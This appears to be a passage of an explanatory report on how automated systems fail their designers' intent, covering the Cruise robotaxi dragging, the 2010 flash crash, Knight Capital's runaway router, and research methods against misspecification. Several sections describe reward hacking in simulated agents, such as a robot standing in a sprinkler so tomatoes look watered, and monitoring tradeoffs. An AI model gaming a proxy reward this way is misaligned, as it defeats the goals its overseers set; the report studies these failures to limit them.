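On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the rule behind the second movement. After a collision, the software chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic, based on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case the software wrongly recorded a side collision and ordered the car to pull over.

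General Motors commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before they collided. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that Exponent found the software made after the impact: it failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and misjudged the car's own position.

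A car that perceived all this correctly would presumably have stayed where it was, because the rule distinguished frontal from side impacts and took account of who had been hit. The dragging was therefore mainly a capability failure. But the designers needed to know whether someone was under the car, and the place of impact is only a rough proxy for that. A cyclist who hits the side of a car can also end up beneath it. If the rule had no separate check for this, a car that identified the side impact perfectly could have dragged the cyclist too. It is unclear from Cruise's short description whether the rule had such a check.

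The designers also had to decide how low the chance of harming someone must be before the car moves. If they regard dragging a person as 10,000 times worse than blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000. That chance could hardly have been that low when the car had just tracked a person landing in front of it and then lost her. With her location unknown, the car should have stayed put, so its software either underestimated the uncertainty or gave too little weight to the possible harm.

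Information about the accident was slow to reach the people who could act on it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission. The full video became available at 2:14 the next morning, but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28, after processing the rest of the car's data. By then an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to see whether the error could recur. It paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California's DMV suspended its permit.

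The DMV said Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met regulators on 3 October. In those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play the full video without mentioning the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some regulators from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise meant to mislead them.

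Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of encountering one is between 0.05% and 0.5% in a 50,000-mile test, and between about 5% and 39% over the five million miles Cruise's cars had driven. All 950 copies of the software had the fault, and Cruise corrected it with an update that would have kept the car stationary.

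### A sell order that followed the crowd

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 comes much closer to a clear case of a bad objective than either car crash. At about 2:40 that afternoon, the price of the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, fell by 5% in five minutes. The price recovered over the next ten minutes, but meanwhile hundreds of individual shares and funds collapsed, some to a penny or less, before they too rebounded.

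Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash and released joint findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They traced the start of the crash to a large investor selling 75,000 E-mini contracts through an automated program. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

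This rule is reasonable on an ordinary day. The investor presumably wanted to sell without pushing the price down much, which requires liquidity, meaning enough people willing to buy near the current price. Heavy trading usually indicates that there are many buyers, so the market should easily absorb the sales of a program that sells more in busy minutes and less in quiet ones.

That afternoon, volume stopped measuring liquidity. In a speech about the investigation, Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, described how the total number of contracts that people had offered to buy shrank over the day:

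| Time | E-mini contracts on offer to buy |
| --- | --- |
| Start of the day | About 100,000 |
| Mid-afternoon | Fewer than 50,000 |
| 2:40 | 15,000 |
| About four minutes later | About 1,000 |

Berman, who led the SEC's work, noted that the usual signs gave little warning. The gap between buying and selling prices stayed narrow, and the number of orders close to the current price had been stable for most of the afternoon. Orders further from the current price were disappearing, but this was visible only in the full order book.

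Meanwhile, volume was high because short-term traders were passing contracts back and forth. Euromoney's *Securities trading* quotes Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, on what the agency's economists called "hot potato volume". Very few of these traders wanted to hold the contracts for long, so their trades raised the volume without adding buyers who would keep what the program sold.

A small hypothetical example shows why the program then sold faster. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a normal minute, and long-term buyers will take 500 of the program's contracts each minute. Short-term traders end up with the rest, and each contract they are left holding adds 20 trades a minute as they pass it around. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume:

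| Minute | Program sells | Long-term buyers take | Short-term traders left holding | Total volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 900 | 500 | 400 | 18,000 |
| 2 | 1,620 | 500 | 1,520 | 40,400 |
| 3 | 3,636 | 500 | 4,656 | 103,120 |

In the fourth minute the program would sell 9,281 contracts, more than ten times as many as in the first, although demand from long-term buyers had not changed. Its own sales had created much of the volume that made it sell more, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law.

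The program is the clearest misspecification of the four cases because it measured volume correctly and followed its rule, and the fault was in the rule itself. The rule wrongly used volume as its measure of liquidity and ignored price. Berman says that without limits on price or time, the program sold much faster than people might have expected. A limit of 500 contracts a minute would have prevented the spiral in the example, but the sale would have taken two and a half hours, exposing the investor to other price movements throughout.

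The fall in the E-mini stopped after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds at 2:45. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise. The program kept running and sold about half of its contracts during this recovery. The rule that had done so much damage minutes earlier now did little visible harm because there were buyers again.

The five-second pause did not stop individual shares from falling. Many firms that normally buy and sell them had set their own limits on losses and positions, and cut back or stopped trading when prices moved too fast. Some couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% and, within a minute, down 36%. Berman calculated that about $25 million of buying at the first of those prices would have prevented the further drop. Each firm's limit was a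 sensible way to protect that firm, but prices fell so far because many firms withdrew while others kept selling.

### The dispute over the flash crash

Critics soon questioned the regulators' account. The individual sales did not line up with all the falls in price, and half of the sales came during the recovery. Berman replied that the order did its damage by changing how other traders behaved, and that this effect took a few minutes to spread. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the asset manager Waddell & Reed, widely named as the seller, had described itself in May as one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day. It said it had not meant to disrupt the market.

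Others blamed high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second. One theory was "quote stuffing", in which a trader floods an exchange with orders. Berman rejected it in *Quote stuffing not to blame for flash crash, Berman insists*. The SEC found that 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume of share trading, about the same as on the days before and after. Berman thought these firms did not start the wave of selling, but joined it as prices fell and did not steady the market. Euromoney's headline suggested that the hot-potato theory might be "a red herring".

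US authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. His orders were large, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. His part in the crash makes it harder to say how much of the fall the sell program caused.

Even if false orders or high-frequency traders started the turmoil, a program that sells more as volume rises would still have sold faster during it, so the diagnosis of the program stands. It remains uncertain how much harm the bad objective did and whether the crash would have happened without it.

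### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital, a large US broker, had the most expensive of these failures relative to the size of its cause, though there was no mistake in the objective. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure on 1 August 2012 to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

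Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 its programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was about to start. They reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July technicians installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, but one technician did not install it on the eighth, and nobody checked the installation.

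The mistake had no effect at first because Knight had no live orders with the flag. When such orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. If a customer wanted 500 shares and the eighth server was sending orders for 100, it should have stopped after five orders, but without the counter it kept sending them.

Knight had received 212 such orders. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned them into more than four million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight with positions worth about $6.65 billion. Knight lost over $460 million. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

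Knight's failure was a software defect, because a system that pursued the firm's objective perfectly would have filled each order and stopped. The eighth server ran old code that Knight had intended to delete, and the replacement code worked on the other seven. One could still call the old code a bad objective, since the server did exactly what it specified, but by that standard almost every programming error would count as misspecification.

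The case is still useful as a contrast, because several of the conditions that make a bad objective costly also made this defect costly. In terms of the cost model, a single faulty unit ran for less than an hour but made errors at a very high rate. The SEC wrote that without controls, such speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Knight received warnings before the market opened, but they had no effect. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them on arrival. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up, but the monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged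 when trading was heavy. Knight also had no written procedures for responding to a serious incident.

A simple automatic limit could have prevented most of the loss. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop new orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second, when a proportional share of the final loss would have been about $140,000. Such a limit works even if nobody knows why the orders are wrong, so it could also have contained a program with a bad objective. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges in the agency's first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to have such controls (SEC, 2013).

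### From one accident to a rate

These investigations are good at showing how a failure happened. Logs show what the Uber software predicted several times a second, and simulations can rerun the last moments with one thing changed, as Volvo did with its emergency brake and Cruise did with its new software. Hardly any of the evidence from ordinary operation is this detailed. A recall table can show that errors became rarer after an update, but not which steps in the software led to a particular error.

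The same investigations provide very little evidence of how often such failures occur, because people investigate only when something goes wrong. Suppose ten companies each program their cars with a rule that would make a car drag a pedestrian in some rare situation, and only one company's cars ever encounter it. The other nine companies would have no accident to report, so someone who read only accident reports would think the rule ten times as dangerous as it has been. Accident reports also can't show whether such situations are more common in deployment than in tests, because that requires counting them in both.

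A single event gives a poor estimate of the injury rate, even when the distance driven is known. Cruise had one pedestrian injury in about five million miles. If injuries occur independently at a constant rate, that record is compatible with rates from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. The uncertainty is even greater because people looked up the mileage only after the injury.

Counting the causes that investigators name would not measure misspecification either, because none of the investigators set out to discover whether a written objective matched what its designers wanted. Readers have to work that out from details collected for other reasons. The NTSB named an inattentive operator as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, so a database of official causes would probably list it under human error and omit the braking rule. The SEC's order concerns whether Knight broke a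 rule about controls, and it is part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

Who pays for an investigation also affects what it covers. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and its report leaves the safety of the cars to technical experts. Smith (2024) points out that the report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover General Motors'. The firm did not interview the regulators who accused Cruise of withholding information, and some former employees declined to talk. Exponent's technical analysis is public only in redacted form.

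Hindsight can mislead even an independent investigator with complete data into concluding that the designers should have written whatever rule would have prevented the crash. A rule that makes a car brake for every uncertain object would also make it brake unnecessarily, and other drivers might hit it from behind. Uber's delay was a bad solution to this real problem. Judging a rule fairly requires knowing how it performs on all the trips that no one investigates, including those on which it prevented a crash.

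In a three-week review, Cruise tried to supply that missing information by estimating the rate of accidents like this one. Even with all of its own data, the company could narrow the rate only to within a factor of ten.

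## Methods for limiting the damage, and how well they have been tested

Most designers know even less than Cruise did about how often their systems will fail, so they need ways to limit the harm from errors they may not know about. Researchers have tested several changes to training and planning in controlled experiments, though nearly always in simulation. Operators have used scope limits, monitoring and automatic stops in the real world, but have rarely made comparisons that would show how much these measures helped.

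### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot normally treats its reward function as the definition of success. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating it instead as evidence of what the designers want. Designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so it is much weaker evidence of what they want in other situations.

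The method describes a reward by a list of weights w, one for each feature of the robot's behaviour, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. If the designers wrote the weights w̃ for a training environment M, the probability that the true weights are w is

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward. φ̃ lists the features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, so w·φ̃ is that behaviour's score if w is the true reward. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designers could have written. A candidate w therefore becomes more probable only if the designers' choice scores well under w compared with the alternatives. Using a larger β means assuming more skilful designers.

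In the paper's main example, a robot has to reach a target over dirt or grass and later encounters lava, which its designer forgot. Suppose the written reward gives 10 points for arriving and takes away 1 for each square crossed, or 3 if the square is grass. In training, the robot can cross 8 squares of dirt or 6 of grass. After deployment, it can take a short route of 4 squares, one of them lava, or a detour over 8 squares of dirt. Two candidates for the true reward give these scores:

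| Candidate | Training: dirt | Training: grass | Deployment: lava | Deployment: detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lava costs nothing extra | 2 | −8 | 6 | 2 |
| Lava costs 100 points extra | 2 | −8 | −94 | 2 |

The candidates agree about everything the robot could have done in training, so the formula does not change their relative probability. If they were equally likely at the start, they remain so, even though the designers wrote the first one. The formula can still make other candidates less likely. One such candidate penalises grass no more than dirt. If it were the true reward, the grass route would score 4, and the designers would probably have written a reward that sent the robot over grass. With β = 1 and only those two routes to choose from, this candidate is about an eighth as likely as either of the others.

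A robot that takes its reward literally drives through the lava for 6 points. Averaging the two candidate reward functions gives the lava route −44, so a robot that used the average would take the detour. But lava might also be valuable, and adding an equally likely candidate in which it earns an extra 100 points brings the average back to 6, so the robot drives in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot judge each option by the lowest score that any plausible candidate gives it.

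The test used a simulated grid world with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. When the robot had a separate indicator for each type of ground, it reliably avoided the lava. In another version, two sensors agreed in training, but lava later gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

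In a harder version of the test, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and no label for lava. The robot still avoided lava if the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. It did worse if the reward relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot scored it.

Inverse reward design addresses unanticipated environments and needs no feedback after release. However, its list of candidate rewards has to include something close to the true reward, and the experiments took place entirely in simulation, with simulated designers.

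### When caution stops the robot

A robot that assumes the worst about anything new will avoid even good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. It may also stay where it is. Worst-case planning needs a point of comparison, and one option is to give the robot's starting position the same score under every candidate reward function. Staying there is then the safest choice whenever the candidates disagree strongly about every route.

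This could happen often in a hospital. If one floor square in fifty is of an unfamiliar kind and these squares are scattered at random, a 50-square route has a 36% chance of avoiding them all. On the other 64% of routes, the robot would have to find a detour, ask for help or stay put.

Later researchers have tried to reduce the uncertainty by getting more information from designers. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) selected the most informative comparisons between reward functions and asked the designer to make them. Their method did substantially better in test environments than the original inverse reward design method.

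Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each training environment and then combined the rewards by the same kind of inference. Across a grid-world task and a motion-planning task for a robot arm, this took people 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all the environments. In new environments, the gap between the score achieved and the best possible score was 69.8% smaller with the combined reward. In the grid-world study, participants saw the ideal route before they wrote any rewards, so they already knew what the robot should do, unlike designers who have forgotten about a hazard such as lava.

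In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) used a program to look for situations the designer might have missed. The program proposes the traffic situation that should reveal most about the true reward, and the designer then revises the reward. In a study with 14 robotics experts and a simplified simulated car, this led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than proposing random situations or the most crowded ones. Some of the behaviour that experts rated worst, including near misses with other cars, had passed all seven automatic checks.

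This kind of search helps with situations that are rare in testing, and it gives designers feedback before release instead of after an accident. But the program can propose only situations its simulator can produce. He and Dragan acknowledge that failures may still occur if deployment is drastically different.

### Training where the shortfall is largest

Minimax-regret training also searches for revealing situations, but uses them to train the system instead of showing them to a designer. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score in a situation and the system's score. The training program keeps choosing situations with high regret, and the system learns to reduce that regret.

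*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives the example of a mouse that earns a point for finding cheese in a maze. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 999 of 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner averages 0.999 points, so ordinary training does little to change this behavior. Its regret, the gap between the best possible score and its own, is 0 in the usual mazes and 1 in the exception. A program that selects mazes with high regret will keep presenting ones like the exception until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

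Choosing the mazes with the lowest scores would not work as well, because the program might pick mazes where a wall blocks off the cheese. Every policy scores zero in those mazes, so the mouse learns nothing from them. Their regret is also zero, so a program that selects for high regret skips them.

The paper proves that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret falls at most ε short of the best score in deployment, for any mix of situations that the training program could have chosen. With a tolerance of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.01 even if every situation in deployment is a distinguishing case. Ordinary training to the same tolerance could allow a loss of 0.4 if the policy loses that much in each distinguishing case, as in the earlier example of the hall and the ward.

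In experiments with three maze games, ordinary training led to the wrong goal in two of the games unless about 10% of the mazes distinguished it from the intended goal. In the third game, about 1% was enough. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The strongest method created new mazes by editing existing ones and used the exact best score for each. It did well in all three games even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

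The weaker methods failed when distinguishing mazes were too rare for the program to find. When the share of these mazes was zero, even the strongest method worked only if its edits could turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

Poor estimates of regret caused another failure. The practical methods used the agent's highest score so far in a maze as their estimate of the best possible score there. If an agent always scores 0.2 in a maze where the best possible score is 1, its estimated regret is zero but its true regret is 0.8. In a game with keys and chests, where agents rarely reached high scores by chance, the maze-editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

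This problem is likely to be worse outside small mazes. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that calculating exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the best possible policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains that the guarantee also requires training to reach an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the program could do better by changing its strategy alone.

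Minimax-regret training addresses distribution shift only among situations that a simulator can produce. The evidence for it comes only from grid worlds. It relies on a correct reward, so it can prevent goal misgeneralisation but not misspecification.

### Discounting doubtful rewards

When the reward itself may be wrong, another option is to trust it less wherever there are signs of doubt. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives each action the score

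J = μ / (1 + λ(α σₘ + β σₕ)).

Here μ is the average of several estimates of the action's value, σₘ is how much those estimates disagree, and σₕ is how much human judges disagree about the reward. λ sets the overall strength of the discount, while α and β weight the two kinds of disagreement. Singha used λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5. With these settings, an action with μ = 4 and both disagreements at 3 scores 4/7, or about 0.57. An action with μ = 2 and both disagreements at 0.2 scores 2/1.4, or about 1.43, so the agent prefers it.

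Singha tested this in grid worlds where trap squares gave 4 points under the proxy but were bad under the true objective, and the goal gave 10. On the largest grid, the method reduced trap visits over 100 runs from about 4,290 to 274, a 93.6% reduction that still left almost three visits per run. The agent's average reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Much of this fall was intended, since the old reward had come largely from traps.

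It is less clear whether the agent did anything useful. In a more detailed comparison, its true return was −4.0, better than the ordinary agent's −19.8 but still negative. On the smallest grid, the agent loses 0.1 points per move and a run lasts at most 40 moves, so an agent that wandered without reaching a trap or the goal would also get −4.0. Singha reports that the agent learned to reach the goal, which is hard to reconcile with this figure.

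The test also made the traps easy to identify, because Singha programmed one of the simulated human judges to give much more erratic ratings at traps than elsewhere. When the judges' disagreement was removed from the formula, trap visits in one test rose from about zero to 4, compared with 16.2 for the ordinary agent. Real judges could easily agree on a wrong answer. For example, if none of them has thought of vases, they will all give full marks to a fast delivery that broke one.

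The method is aimed mainly at unfamiliar situations and unreliable feedback. Singha also tried it on two simulated walking robots, where it kept scores near a reference level while other methods scored higher. Singha attributes the higher scores to those methods exploiting the simulator, although some could reflect better walking. Training takes two to three times as much computation, and Singha did not test the method with real people or hardware.

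### Staying close to a trusted policy

Designers may know more about how an existing policy behaves than about where their reward is wrong. *Correlated Proxies* uses this knowledge by penalising a new policy for moving away from a reference policy. Training maximises

proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²).

As before, χ² measures how far the mix of situations and actions has moved. Under the reference policy, r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens.

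If the office robot starts spending 20% of its time in the lobby instead of 1%, χ² is about 3.6. With σ equal to 1, the penalty is about 0.83 at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.65 at a correlation of 0.5, so a change that raises the proxy by one point is worthwhile only in the first case.

The experiments covered five tasks. In the glucose task, patients' health was the true objective and cost was the proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice. In a tomato-watering task, the robot could collect proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes looked watered. For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true objective. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better:

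| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in every task, and the policies trained with it always outperformed the reference policy. In the traffic and glucose tasks, they achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the epidemic task only 11%. This shows that the restriction can make a policy much less useful when good behaviour is far from current practice.

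Developers of language models already use a related penalty, which limits changes in the model's choice of words. Limiting changes in actions is less effective when small changes accumulate. One insulin dose that is slightly too small does little harm, but the simulated controller doses 288 times a day, so repeated underdosing can push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising only changes in actions did not meaningfully improve on the reference policy in either the glucose or the epidemic task.

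For these results, the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength for each task, which designers of real systems could not do. Liu and colleagues chose the strength without the true reward, by training for the worst reward consistent with an assumed correlation. The assumed correlations that worked best ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose one yet.

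They also found that policies trained with the original penalty still entered some situations the reference policy never reached. The network that estimates the distance between policies had received too little training, and training it more reduced the problem. They detected no such situations in the epidemic and glucose tasks, but they warn that the network may have missed them.

Penalising distance from the reference policy helps with shifts caused by the system's own optimisation. It offers less protection when the surroundings change, because a correlation measured in the test hall may not hold in a hospital. Operators could first run the reference policy in the hospital and measure the correlation again, but they would need some reliable information about true success. All the tests were in simulators except the one with the language model, which used another model's judgments in place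 of people's.

### Narrow scopes and staged release

An operating scope specifies where a system may go and excludes everywhere else, so it can keep the system out of unanticipated environments without anyone having to list them. It can also counter distribution shift by keeping deployment similar to the tests. The best real-world evidence is Waymo's restriction of freeway driving, which prevented further errors on freeways while it lasted but also removed the freeway service.

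Suspending operation in dangerous conditions disrupts less service when operators can identify those conditions precisely. If 5% of a fleet's trips happen in rain and those trips produce 60% of its errors, parking the cars when it rains prevents most of the errors with little loss of service. If the operators cannot tell what the errors have in common, they may have to suspend the whole fleet.

Staged release limits the number of copies that make an error before someone discovers it. In the earlier hospital example, releasing 5,000 robots at once caused a loss of $212,000 before engineers corrected the error. If the maker had released 50 robots first, the third report would have arrived after 120 days and the repair would have taken another 20, but the total loss would have been $14,000.

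Meanwhile, the other 4,950 robots would have sat unused for 140 days. If using each robot was worth $5 a day, the delay would have cost about $3.5 million, far more than staging saved. But if each incident cost $40,000 instead of $400, staging would have saved $19.8 million. Staging is therefore easiest to justify when a single error could be very serious.

Staged deployment can also miss an error. Knight Capital's staged installation did not reveal the fault because no live orders were using the faulty code yet, and Waymo detected the first known school-bus error only after deploying its August 2025 update widely. A first stage catches an error only if it includes the conditions that trigger the error and someone notices the result. Some errors, such as those caused by several trading algorithms learning together, may not appear until many copies are running.

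This record probably understates the value of staging, because an error that engineers catch in the first stage is unlikely to lead to a recall or an investigation. Measuring the effect would require comparing updates that companies released in stages with similar updates they released all at once, including the ones that went well.

### Monitoring and human help

Monitoring addresses sparse feedback directly, and it helped Waymo find the school-bus error. But it only works if someone acts on the information, and Knight's warnings went unread.

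False alarms are also a serious problem when errors are rare. Suppose a robot makes a harmful error once in 10,000 trips, and a monitor detects 90% of these errors but also raises an alarm on 1% of normal trips. Staff would have to check about 111 false alarms for every real error it detects. A monitor with fewer false alarms would save them time but might miss more errors.

Human assistance helps with unanticipated environments because a person can recognise things the designers never considered, such as a drip line or a police officer's gesture. But people can give a wrong answer, as Waymo's assistant did in Austin, or fail to pay attention, as Uber's operator did in Tempe. Neither case shows how often human help prevents accidents.

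The staff time needed to answer requests for help rises quickly if the system is cautious. The hospital's robots make 2,000 trips a day. If they ask for help on 2% of trips and each request takes three minutes, assistants spend two hours a day answering. If they ask whenever a route includes unfamiliar flooring, which 64% of routes did in the earlier example, answering takes about 64 hours a day.

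### Automatic halts

An automatic halt can act faster than a person. The strongest real-world example is the five-second pause during the 2010 flash crash. E-mini prices began to recover after the pause, even though the sell program was still running. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but there is no similar crash without a pause to compare it with.

Automatic stops can also do harm. That afternoon, individual firms' limits took buyers out of the market. A market-wide pause avoids this problem because it stops sellers too, but it also blocks people with good reasons to trade.

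For a single trading agent, a limit on losses is easy to specify. If a rule had closed each account in the first Alpha Arena contest once it had lost 20%, the average loss would have been about 9% instead of 28%. This assumes that the rule could close positions at that level and that neither of the two profitable accounts ever fell that far. The rule would also have closed any account that was about to recover.

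A halt can respond only to what it measures. Knight's $2 million limit was not connected, but it could have worked because the faulty trades showed up as a growing position. A hospital could stop its robots after three collisions in an hour, but the robots would go on pulling out drip lines if nobody recorded those incidents as collisions.
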